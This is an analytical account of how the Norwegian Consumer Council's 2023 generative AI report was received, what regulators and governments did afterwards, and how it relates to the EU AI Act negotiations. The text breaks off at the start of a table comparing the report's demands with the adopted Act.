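# How the Norwegian Consumer Council's Generative AI Report Was Received and What It Influenced

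## The 2023 report, the joint campaign and the press coverage

The Norwegian Consumer Council published *Ghost in the machine*, a report on how generative AI can harm consumers, on 20 June 2023. Generative AI systems learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to produce new text, images, sound or video. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. On the day the report came out, consumer groups in 13 European countries used it to press their national authorities to investigate. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that would apply in full no earlier than 2026.

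The Norwegian state funds the Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), which works independently as an advocate for consumers. The Council can file complaints and run campaigns, but it cannot fine companies or order them to do anything, so it relies on persuading others to act. Those powers belong to the Norwegian Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet), which enforces consumer law, and the data protection authority (Datatilsynet), which enforces the GDPR, the EU data protection law that also applies in Norway.

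### What Forbrukerrådet argued

Forbrukerrådet wrote *Ghost in the machine* (2023) between February and May that year and included no research published after 1 June. It had help from BEUC, the Brussels federation of national consumer organisations to which it belongs, and from specialists at vzbv (the German consumer federation), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the digital-rights group Access Now. Academics at the University of Bergen also contributed. The original is in English and an outside agency translated it into Norwegian, which suggests that the report was intended first for readers in Brussels rather than Oslo.

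The longest chapter catalogues harms: systems that outsiders cannot inspect, confident factual errors, manipulation, biased output, the use of personal data without people's knowledge, fraud, security holes, the replacement of human staff, energy and water use, and the badly paid labour behind the models. Most of the evidence comes from press reports and academic papers rather than Forbrukerrådet's own tests. For instance, *Time* magazine had revealed that Kenyan workers earned under two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexual text so that ChatGPT would produce less of it. Another example is an American organisation for people with eating disorders, which shut its staffed helpline as it brought in a chatbot.

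Forbrukerrådet's argument about manipulation matters most for what came later. Developers choose whether a chatbot uses emojis, speaks in the first person or professes feelings. People read intention into fluent language even when they know that a machine produced it, so disclosing this does not remove the effect. The main example is Replika, an app that simulates a romantic partner and sells extras such as "selfies" and a virtual marriage. When its developer cut back the app's features after the Italian data protection authority intervened, some users were heartbroken, although the company had never hidden that Replika was software. Another example is My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, which gave a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl cheerful advice about sex with a 31-year-old. Forbrukerrådet concluded from such cases that content simulating human emotion is "inherently manipulative", though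 the demand it based on this argument is more careful. The cases support only the weaker claim that such a design can manipulate people, especially when the company earns money from their attachment.

In the spring of 2023, prominent warnings about AI concerned hypothetical systems with human-level abilities, and an open letter had asked developers to pause. Forbrukerrådet deliberately left this subject out of its report. It argued that such systems did not exist, and that talk of a future threat to humanity drew attention away from discrimination, privacy and fairness in products already on sale.

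The legal chapter rests on the idea that a technology-neutral law does not stop applying because a product is new. In three fields Forbrukerrådet found the answer clear:

- The GDPR applies wherever personal data enters a system as training material or as a prompt, and wherever it comes out in an answer, even a false one.
- The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids misleading and aggressive selling, applies when a company uses generative AI in its dealings with consumers.
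- Competition law applies to any developer that abuses a dominant position.

Other laws offered consumers less certain protection. The product safety directive then in force did not clearly cover software or mental health, though a replacement due at the end of 2024 would cover both. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, probably did not cover stand-alone chatbots. The existing liability directive most likely gave consumers no claim for damage from wrong information. The directive on commercial practices protects "transactional decisions", but only non-binding guidance from the European Commission extends that term to a decision to keep using a service, which leaves a gap for companion chatbots. In the Norwegian Consumer Council's launch release, *New report* (2023), its director of digital policy, Finn Myrstad, said that many of the challenges "can be tackled using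 the laws we already have". The legal chapter supports that claim, but with much more doubt than he expressed.

The argument is strongest on data protection. In March 2023, the Italian authority had objected that OpenAI appeared to have no legal basis for training its model on Italians' personal data. Forbrukerrådet reasoned that the objection would hold for everyone in the EU, since the GDPR is the same law throughout. The GDPR also gives people a right to have false information about them corrected, and OpenAI conceded in its privacy policy that it might not always be able to correct it. The company could in theory remove Europeans' data from its training sets and start again, but that would take an enormous amount of work and would probably delay development. Forbrukerrådet therefore asked whether general-purpose models and the GDPR "can coexist in their current form".

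The alternative in mid-2023 was a voluntary code of conduct, which the Commission planned to draw up with industry within months. Forbrukerrådet rejected it, arguing that the Commission takes part in the closing negotiations on EU laws and could hardly be impartial on the AI Act while bargaining with companies over the same subject. It also argued that a code written before the law might contradict it, and that industry codes tend to settle at the lowest common denominator, with no independent oversight or enforcement. Forbrukerrådet thought authorities would do better to spend the years before the AI Act applied enforcing existing law.

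### The demands

The final chapter turns all this into demands on authorities, lawmakers and companies. In condensed form:

1. **Enforcement now.** Authorities should investigate generative AI at once under existing law, with enough money and expertise, and with the power to order product recalls or the deletion of unlawful systems.
2. **A human to talk to.** Consumers should be able to deal with a person instead of a machine where this is relevant, as in customer service, at no extra cost.
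3. **Individual and collective rights.** Consumers should have rights to object and to get an explanation when a model helps make a significant decision about them, to have their data deleted from models, to receive compensation, and to act collectively through consumer organisations.
4. **Limits on imitating people.** Lawmakers should ban certain manipulative techniques, which may mean restricting first-person language, emojis and simulated emotion, depending on context and more strictly for children.
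5. **Disclosure.** Companies should tell consumers when they are interacting with generative AI, when AI made content that may affect their decisions, and when commercial interests shape the output.
6. **A public register.** Developers should enter their baseline models in one central public system.
7. **Independent audits.** Researchers and authorities should be able to examine models, training data, labelling and content moderation.
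8. **Clear liability.** The rules should settle which company in the supply chain answers for harm.
9. **Energy reporting.** Companies should publish energy use, water use and carbon emissions over a model's whole life, and commit to reductions with deadlines.

Forbrukerrådet also suggested that some systems, such as those likely to exploit children, might need an authority's approval before release. It said the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act already contained several of its demands, namely rights to information, complaint and collective redress. This makes it harder to trace any later rule back to the report.

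### The launch on 20 June 2023

The Norwegian Consumer Council launched its report as part of a campaign already begun by BEUC, a federation with 46 member organisations in 32 countries by Techzine's count. BEUC had called for an official inquiry on 30 March, in *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), and had written to European networks of authorities in April. On 20 June, *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) announced that BEUC's members were now approaching their national authorities and had timed this to coincide with the Norwegian publication. Most newspapers quoted Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, who asked the authorities to start work and "not wait idly" for harm to happen first.

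Accounts of the launch give 13, 14 or 15 participants because they count different things. BEUC's release gives 14 countries, but its footnote names 14 organisations in 13 countries, two of them Greek. Forbrukerrådet's release gives 14 participants besides Forbrukerrådet itself. Its list leaves out one of the Greek groups and adds the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum of consumer groups from both sides of the Atlantic. TACD's version of the release, *Generative AI threatens consumer rights*, gives 15 others. No German group appears on any of the lists, though vzbv had helped with the report, and the French group UFC-Que Choisir showed its support only by publishing an article for consumers.

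The Danish letter shows what the authorities received. In *Opfordring til at undersøge konsekvenserne af generativ kunstig intelligens* (2023), a call to investigate the consequences of generative AI, the consumer organisation Forbrugerrådet Tænk wrote to Denmark's digital ministry, with copies to the business ministry, the data protection authority and the consumer ombudsman. It linked to the Norwegian report and then went through the risks field by field: safety, consumer protection, data protection, vulnerable consumers and competition. Some of the examples are concrete. ChatGPT had given outdated advice on breast cancer and invented health organisations to back it up. The AI Act, the Danes warned, would probably not take full effect for another three to four years. They asked for an investigation as soon as possible and for close coordination between the authorities, but the letter names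 no company as a defendant and makes no formal legal complaint, so it left the recipients free to decide what, if anything, to do. (On Snapchat's My AI the group had already sent the data protection authority a separate, more specific request.)

In the United States, TACD (2023) wrote to President Joe Biden, asking his administration to enforce existing law, be cautious with generative AI in the public sector, introduce new rules and ban clearly harmful uses. It also asked that the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for talks between the EU and the United States, not undermine binding standards once they existed. Myrstad signed for the European side, and Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, signed for the American side. TACD cited reports from three members, Public Citizen, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Forbrukerrådet,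 whose report was *Ghost in the machine*. It also praised steps the administration had already taken.

### Press coverage

Most outlets led with the call for investigations and treated the report as support for it. The Associated Press story, *Europe, US urged to investigate the type of AI that powers systems like ChatGPT* (2023), first mentions the Norwegian report in its seventh paragraph. Many general readers saw this version, which ran in The Independent in London and on the local news site News4Jax in Florida. The passage it quotes about consumers left unprotected from a fast-developing technology matches a sentence in the Danish letter almost word for word. The reporter had evidently read one of the national letters, and the match also suggests that the national groups had worked from a common draft.

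Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities to launch investigations*, written for a specialist readership in Brussels, opens in the same way and goes straight to Pachl's quotation. National Technology News's *European consumer groups raise 'serious concerns' about generative AI* does much the same. *Consumer groups call on EU regulators to probe generative AI risks*, in the Indian newspaper The Siasat Daily, stays very close to BEUC's wording. Decision Marketing's *Regulators urged to act now on 'generative AI harms'* reproduces nearly everything Pachl said and adds some background on British policy.

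American outlets led with the letter to Biden. Fox Business's *Consumer groups call on US and EU to regulate AI that powers ChatGPT* mentions the report late and doesn't give its title. MediaPost's *Watchdog Seeks Ban On 'Harmful' Uses Of AI* quotes from the report's chapter on harms. TACD's list of its media coverage (2023) adds the legal news service Law360 and a few smaller sites.

Computer Weekly's *Norwegian data privacy experts sound alarm over generative AI* appeared three weeks later, on 11 July according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norwegian Consumer Council warns of generative AI threats* (2023). It mentioned the report near the top but gave most of its space to an interview with Tobias Judin, who headed the international section at Datatilsynet. Judin explained that deleting the training data does not end a developer's privacy problem, because an attacker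 with the right queries may still be able to identify people whose data went into the model. If an authority orders a company to erase someone's data, the company may therefore have to scrap the model. Judin was describing the technology rather than vouching for the report, but his account agrees with Forbrukerrådet's on the central legal difficulty, and his agency can enforce the GDPR.

That interview was the closest the coverage came to checking the report. The Associated Press, Fox Business, MediaPost and Decision Marketing repeated the report's claims without testing them. Some outlets also made small mistakes. Agence Europe and Fox Business placed all 13 campaign countries in the EU, although Norway, Iceland and North Macedonia are outside it. Fox Business and Decision Marketing mistook the number of countries in the campaign for the number BEUC covers.

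### Industry and legal reaction

None of these stories, nor Computer Weekly's, includes a reply from an AI developer such as OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, or from a European trade association. MediaPost cites the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, but for a separate warning that AI could harm privacy and promote bias without "appropriate and reasonable protections". If anything, that warning supports the campaigners' premise, though the Chamber and the campaigners could easily disagree about which protections are "reasonable".

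The only sceptical comment came from the British law firm Lewis Silkin, in a short note for clients. The firm summarised the report neutrally, then called the EU's approach "arguably unworkable", saying that most generative AI then in use would break the new laws. It contrasted this with Britain's lighter regime and the £100 million the British government had put into a taskforce on the underlying models. The firm was criticising EU legislation, not *Ghost in the machine*, but the criticism applies equally to the report, which wanted that legislation to be stricter.

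Forbrukerrådet had answered this objection in advance, writing that lawmakers must base rules on what is necessary to make the technology safe for consumers, not on what industry says is technically feasible. The two sides hardly disagree on the facts, since Forbrukerrådet itself doubted that current models could comply with the GDPR. But the law firm thinks a rule that most existing products would break is probably a bad rule, while Forbrukerrådet thinks the products went on sale too early. Forbrukerrådet's position is consistent, and it matches how the law treats unsafe toys and untested medicines. However, while the report mentions benefits such as cheaper legal advice, it does not estimate what consumers would lose if companies withdrew or delayed services in order to comply.

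## How regulators and governments responded

The campaign's first demand was that authorities immediately investigate generative AI under existing laws. Some had started before Forbrukerrådet published its report, and the best-known action against ChatGPT in Europe came almost three months earlier.

### Investigations that came before the report

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT. On 30 March the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American civil society group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. BEUC made its first call for European investigations the same day and said the American complaint had prompted it. Meyer reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (2023) that BEUC's spokesperson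 hoped product safety, data protection and consumer authorities would all act. Niko Härting, a Berlin technology lawyer, saw "no chance" that EU-level regulators would act while the AI Act was under negotiation.

In April BEUC wrote to the CPC network, through which European consumer authorities act jointly against cross-border breaches, and to its counterpart for product safety. BEUC argued that false chatbot answers that look reliable can mislead consumers and lead to deceptive advertising, according to Kitco's *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* (2023). It asked the consumer authorities to find out where such systems were in use and what remedies were available. The June letters made much the same request to national authorities.

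Data protection authorities moved faster. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where they coordinate, created a ChatGPT taskforce in April, and BEUC acknowledged in its June release that the taskforce already existed. Authorities in Spain, France and several German states opened investigations that spring, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum essay *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Poland's authority opened one after a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. The authority in Hesse, a German state, shared the Italian concerns but warned against "hasty assessments", according to Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023).

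There was little geographic overlap between these investigations and the campaign. Of the countries just named, only Italy and Spain had a consumer group on BEUC's list of participants in June, and authorities in both countries had already started investigating by then.

The Italian ban also led to changes in ChatGPT. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks. The Garante let the service resume on terms that included confirming parental consent for users aged 13 to 18, and it continued its inquiry. The campaign sought changes of this kind, but the Garante had obtained these before the campaign began.

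### The authorities that received the letters

Norway's consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, joined the panel debate at the launch of *Ghost in the machine*. In its annual report, *Årsrapport 2023*, the agency took the same legal position as Forbrukerrådet, that the Norwegian marketing law is technology-neutral and that the agency must protect consumers when companies use AI too. It listed the panel as part of its AI work that year, along with working with foreign colleagues on how AI can challenge consumer rights and putting the subject on the programme of a Nordic consumer conference.

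Forbrukertilsynet named no case against a chatbot provider in that passage, although it named Zalando, Amazon, Nintendo and PayPal in other matters in the same chapter. The agency may still have acted, since it said confidentiality kept it from naming all the companies it was pursuing through the CPC network.

Forbrukertilsynet's resources and instructions may explain part of the difference between what it said and what it did. Its supervision department had the equivalent of 32 full-time staff, and the agency froze hiring throughout 2023. The Ministry of Children and Families had set five enforcement priorities for that year: environmental claims, digital marketing and contract terms, the electricity market, financial services, and a law on corporate transparency. AI was not a separate priority, though it could fall under digital marketing and contract terms. Of the 382 cases that the agency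 took up with businesses, 322 fell within the priority areas.

The agency also said that some of the debate on AI, for example about mental health, went beyond traditional consumer protection. Forbrukerrådet had found a similar gap in the law for companion chatbots. That gap may leave an agency that polices marketing and contracts with few grounds to act.

There is less public evidence about the other recipients. BEUC's *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (October 2023) recalls its requests to the authorities, but the only investigation it mentions is American. Forbrukerrådet's annual report for 2023 describes its AI work but mentions no reply from Datatilsynet, the CPC network, or the Danish or Dutch authorities. Campaigners usually publicise a success, so their silence suggests that the letters led to no early investigation. It is weak evidence about whether the authorities replied,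 since an authority can reply privately and a press release on the AI Act had no need to mention it.

By March 2026, Italy's Garante was still the only authority in Europe to have published a final decision on GDPR breaches from ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Norway's Datatilsynet and its Danish and Dutch counterparts had therefore published none, though they may have closed inquiries without announcing it.

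The campaign reached the European Parliament within two weeks. On 3 July 2023, Gianantonio Da Re, an Italian member of the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, cited the consumer groups' warning in a written question to the European Commission, *Artificial intelligence and consumer protection* (2023). He asked how the Commission would set up research to protect consumers from AI, particularly those working in culture and the arts, and what else it planned to do. He did not ask about the timing of enforcement of existing law, which the groups had written about.

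### The taskforce's findings and the Italian fine

In May 2024, the EDPB taskforce reported that OpenAI's transparency measures helped people avoid misreading ChatGPT's output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). On this view, a company cannot meet its duty to process accurate personal data just by disclosing that its chatbot makes mistakes. Forbrukerrådet had raised a related difficulty in 2023. The taskforce called its views preliminary and said that national investigations were still under way.

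In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, having found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. In March 2023 the authority had only suspected this, and Forbrukerrådet had based much of its legal argument on that suspicion. The Garante also faulted OpenAI's privacy policy, its lack of age verification and its failure to notify the authority of a data breach on 20 March 2023, which had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media.

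A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court published its full reasoning on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. It decided only that the Garante was the wrong authority to impose the penalty, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the member state where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. If a company has no establishment in the EU, any national authority may act against it. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised this as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had opened formal proceedings, but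 it did not adopt its decision until November.

The Garante had foreseen the problem, so it sent Ireland the files on continuing infringements and kept those on OpenAI infringements that had ended before the recognition, according to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm. The court rejected that division. Relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, it held that a pending case moves to the lead authority, whatever kind of infringement it concerns, unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. Other national authorities had handed their files to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm says that the allegations survive and that the Irish authority will presumably take them up.

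Forbrukerrådet's argument in the June letters that the Italian objection would hold throughout the EU was right on the substance of the law, but it did not address which authority would apply it. A data protection authority that opened a case against OpenAI on the day of the launch would have had just under eight months to finish before the case moved to Ireland under the one-stop shop. The Garante started almost three months earlier and did not finish until November 2024. The campaign was right about the urgency, but even a prompt and willing authority would probably have run out of time. The one-stop shop does not bind authorities that enforce consumer or product safety law, so it does not explain their actions.

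The Italian case still achieved something. The Cross-Border Data Forum essay argues that OpenAI made its changes in 2023 because a regulator forced it to, and that pressure from authorities helped push it and other AI companies to establish a presence in Europe. If that is right, the Garante's pressure contributed to OpenAI's move to Ireland, which later led the regulator to lose the case.

### The Danish minister's reply

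The best-documented official response to *Ghost in the machine* came from Denmark. Forbrukerrådet presented the report to the Danish parliament's committee on digitalisation and IT on 29 November 2023. In Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 66* (2023), the committee then asked Marie Bjerre, the minister responsible for digital affairs, to comment on the recommendations in Forbrukerrådet's slides. She replied on 22 December.

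The slides were narrower than the report. Forbrukerrådet called for enforcement of existing law, robust government policies and new legislation, and set out eight principles. Six restated consumer rights from the report's demands, such as compensation and the right to deal with a human. The other two were that generative AI must not undermine established rights, and that companies must make all these rights usable in practice. The eight principles did not include independent audits, a public register, energy reporting or limits on simulated emotion. The slides gave companion chatbots as an example of manipulation, but no principle addressed them. Bjerre therefore never had to take a position on limiting simulated emotion, Forbrukerrådet's most distinctive demand.

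Bjerre (2023) replied in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Udvalget for Digitalisering og It* that the recommendations described some of the challenges well and that she greatly appreciated them. She saw a need to regulate AI and thought the newly agreed AI Act struck the right balance because its requirements increase with risk, but she warned against slowing innovation unnecessarily. She stressed that AI providers had always had to follow existing law, and she fully agreed that effective enforcement of existing and future law was essential. In her view, most of the recommendations were already part of existing law or would be addressed by future law.

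A government minister conceded the report's main legal premise, confirming in writing that AI providers are not exempt from existing law while they wait for AI-specific legislation, and that authorities must enforce existing law. Campaigners can quote this statement to her or her successors.

But Bjerre made no commitments, announcing no investigation and promising no money. A minister cannot order an independent data protection authority to open a case, though she can argue for its budget. Bjerre also did not mention Forbrugerrådet Tænk's June letter to the digital ministry. By saying "most", she implied that some recommendations had no current or planned legal backing, but she did not say which.

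The reply is weakest where it groups existing law with coming law, because the campaign's complaint was about the years before the new law applied. Consumers could not yet use the AI Act in December 2023, and Bjerre did not say which of the eight principles depended on it. The minister's agreement that the law must work "effectively" commits her to little, because she did not say which authority should do what, or when.

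### Norwegian documents and Forbrukerrådet's own account

Two Norwegian public bodies drew on the report within six months. In December 2023, Teknologirådet, which advises parliament and the government on technology, and NIM, the national human rights institution, published *Generativ kunstig intelligens og ytringsfrihet*, a joint study of generative AI and freedom of expression. It cites the Consumer Council on why it is hard to explain what a language model does. Developers know how they collected and labelled the training data, how they tested the model and what they adjusted along the way, and they decide how much of this to publish. The two bodies added that consumers' interests call for as much openness as possible.

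The citation makes fair but limited use of the report's argument on transparency. The measures the two bodies discussed, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, verification tools and support for edited news media, concern public debate more than consumer law. Neither body speaks for the government, so the citation shows only that informed people in public institutions had read the report.

Forbrukerrådet made modest claims about the results, limited to visibility and standing. In its annual report for 2023, *På lag med forbrukerne i 70 år* (2024), it wrote that *Ghost in the machine* had received much attention and that it had presented the report to authorities in Norway, Denmark and the EU. It did not name the Norwegian authorities or describe any commitment from the government. Its board added that the organisation had positioned itself as an important actor on technology.

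The same document lists six "important consumer victories" of the year, and the AI report is not among them. The list covers:

- an age limit for buying energy drinks
- action against misleading climate claims by airlines
- scrutiny of high invoice fees
- a ban on marketing unhealthy food to children
- a review of the tenancy law
- a fine for the dating app Grindr

Forbrukerrådet counted preliminary steps as victories. Its list included the Norwegian parliament asking the government to introduce a limit on energy drinks, and Forbrukertilsynet beginning to look into invoice fees. If Forbrukertilsynet had opened a comparable inquiry into chatbots and Forbrukerrådet had known of it, the list would very likely have included it.

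Forbrukerrådet can also get an authority to act by filing a complaint against a specific company, as it did in 2020 when it complained to Datatilsynet that Grindr was sharing personal data unlawfully. Datatilsynet fined Grindr 65 million kroner, and the Norwegian privacy appeals board upheld the fine in September 2023. Unlike the Danish letter of June 2023, such a complaint gives an authority something specific to decide, but the process is slow. The Grindr case took more than three years, so an annual report signed nine months after the launch of the generative AI report came too early to rule out later effects.

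### The United States

TACD's letter to President Biden is even harder to connect with a result. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023 over its data collection and false statements by ChatGPT. BEUC mentioned the investigation in October without claiming any part in it. If an outside complaint helped bring it about, it was more likely the one the Center for AI and Digital Policy filed with the FTC on 30 March, which named OpenAI. TACD wrote to the president nearly three months later, about generative AI in general.

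Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, four months after the letter. The timing is weak evidence that the letter influenced the order, because TACD had itself praised steps the administration was already taking, and many other groups were pressing the White House on AI that year.

### Enforcement in late 2026

With the Italian fine annulled, European data protection authorities have no penalty in force against OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT. They have had more success with other companies, often without fining them. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using such posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum essay describes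 these as real gains but notes that they set no precedents to show companies what the law requires.

The Garante has also fined Character Technologies €158,000 for failures in protecting data and minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters and is similar to the companion apps that worried Forbrukerrådet in 2023. The fine is about a hundredth of the annulled fine against OpenAI.

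The broadest new duties come from the Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission designated ChatGPT a large search engine on 31 August 2026, as NRK reported in *Strengere EU-regler for ChatGPT, Reddit og Roblox* (2026). OpenAI must now assess whether its systems do enough to prevent the spread of illegal content, avoid harm to minors and protect users' physical and mental health. In its 2023 report, Forbrukerrådet thought the Act probably did not cover stand-alone chatbots, and the designation settles that question for the largest of them.

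The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act because it had passed 45 million average monthly users in the EU. This did not depend on the campaign persuading anyone, and the EU had adopted the Act shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The designation is not a finding that OpenAI has broken any rule. Because the threshold is based on user numbers rather than risk, a companion app with a small and deeply attached following can stay below it.

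## The campaign and the EU AI Act negotiations

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, six days before Forbrukerrådet published *Ghost in the machine*. The vote was 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament's summary of its amendments. The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had settled its position in December 2022. The remaining step was the trilogues, the closed talks in which the three institutions agree on a final text. The first began immediately after the Parliament's vote and the second followed on 18 July, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2023). The report could therefore affect only the negotiations between late June and the deal in December 2023.

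Forbrukerrådet had worked from an earlier compromise, which two parliamentary committees approved on 11 May. It thought this draft much better for consumers than the Commission's, so in the trilogues it mainly aimed to keep what the Parliament had added. At the launch, BEUC's Ursula Pachl asked the EU institutions to resist lobbying by large technology companies to weaken the law.

### What the negotiators disagreed about

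The Commission had written its proposal before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, and required very little for everything else. A general chatbot has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. Forbrukerrådet pointed out that most providers would have few duties or none, and that member states could not add duties of their own.

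The Council of the EU proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if someone might use it for a high-risk purpose, but exempting any provider that in good faith ruled out all such uses in its instructions. Forbrukerrådet thought this would either classify nearly every generative system as high-risk or encourage meaningless disclaimers. *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models*, from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made the same objection, so it was not limited to consumer groups.

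The Parliament instead proposed rules for the underlying model. It defined a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Providers of both open and closed models would have to reduce risks to health, safety and the rule of law, control the quality of their data, and keep technical documentation. Providers of generative models would also have to safeguard against unlawful output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

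Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise with stricter duties for more powerful models. On 23 October, the day before a negotiating session, BEUC warned that the approach in leaked documents was unclear and might leave all but the largest companies with weak transparency duties. In the same statement, BEUC mentioned Forbrukerrådet's report in one sentence as background, but based no particular demand on it. This mention is the clearest documented link between the report and the trilogues.

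The talks then nearly failed. On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Companies would publish data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. The law would cover applications rather than models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

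Forbrukerrådet had rejected almost exactly this proposal in June. There is no public sign that the negotiators drew on its argument, and many others also objected to the paper. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after more than 36 hours of talks. It imposed binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models and added stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The deal kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply. The three governments failed to replace the law with self-regulation, but the deal adopted the tiered approach that BEUC disliked.

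### Consumer groups and the other campaigners

BEUC had its own programme for the trilogues. In July it asked negotiators to keep the Parliament's text on most points, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*. Its letter to policymakers of 2 October, BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), asked for rules on all generative AI and for five consumer rights:

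- to complain to an authority
- to take an authority to court if it fails to act
- to know that a high-risk system is in use
- to get an explanation of a decision
- to seek redress collectively

All five were already in the Parliament's position. The letter does not mention the Norwegian report, but it names Replika, Forbrukerrådet's main example of a manipulative chatbot, as a product that would fall outside the Act if the rules covered only high-risk uses. BEUC may have taken the example from the report, to which it had contributed, but the Italian action against Replika had already drawn attention to the app.

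The German federation vzbv, another contributor, also defended the Parliament's text. Its *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023) supported the duties for foundation models behind generative systems, and its *AI* (2023) called for strong rights against AI operators and independent audits. Both organisations would have lobbied on the Act even without *Ghost in the machine*. The report is better seen as a product of this lobbying network than as the source of the network's ideas.

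Digital-rights groups ran a parallel campaign. EDRi, a network of such groups, coordinated a broad coalition that in July urged negotiators to put people and fundamental rights first (EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023)). These groups gave much of their attention to how states may use AI, especially in policing, border control and face recognition. Two contributors to the Norwegian report, Daniel Leufer of Access Now and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, came from this side of the debate. The two campaigns also worked together when BEUC and more than 100 civil society organisations signed an open letter against a "filter" that would let developers decide for themselves that a listed system was not high-risk.

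The Future of Life Institute (2023), which had published the open letter asking developers to pause, also made recommendations for the trilogues. It worried mainly about the capabilities of advanced models, a subject Forbrukerrådet had deliberately left out. But both organizations wanted outsiders to examine the models rather than rely on what developers said about them.

Unlike these allies, consumer groups started from the person who uses or buys a product. BEUC thought the rules should apply to both large and small companies, because the size of the company makes no difference to the person harmed. There are reasons to treat them differently, since a fault in a widely used model reaches far more people and a small developer can less easily afford compliance. However, a model's size is a poor guide to whether a company will exploit a lonely user's attachment, the harm that most distinguished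 Forbrukerrådet's report. Consumer groups also wanted people to be able to enforce the law themselves, through complaints and group lawsuits, whereas the Commission's draft had left nearly all enforcement to authorities.

### What industry asked for

Business associations were lobbying on the same articles. In June 2023 the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan asked negotiators to keep the Commission's technology-neutral approach to foundation models, narrow the definition of high-risk AI, and protect trade secrets and source code (*EU AI Act*, 2023). In September DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, published a paper on generative AI and warned against sacrificing quality for speed. In October DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents the technology industry, asked for a more focused definition of AI and more consultation with industry experts.

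Much of this was ordinary lobbying, open to any interest group, but companies had better access to national governments. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the November reversal to pressure on Germany, France and Italy from their domestic AI companies, the best known being Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Industry had earlier pushed to exclude general-purpose systems from the Act altogether, according to a report by the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory that Forbrukerrådet cited.

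Neither side got everything it wanted. Lewiatan wanted the Commission's approach to foundation models, but the Act regulates general-purpose models directly. Industry did better on the filter for high-risk systems. Under the adopted Article 6, a provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid the high-risk duties by documenting that it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. BEUC and the other signatories had wanted every listed system to count as high-risk.

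### The demands and the adopted law

The table compares Forbrukerrådet's main demands with the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) as originally adopted. The last column covers the Commission's proposal and the 14 June amendments in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

| Demand | Adopted Act | Outcome | In a draft before 20 June 2023? |
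|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Article 50(1), unless it is obvious | Met | Yes, Commission |
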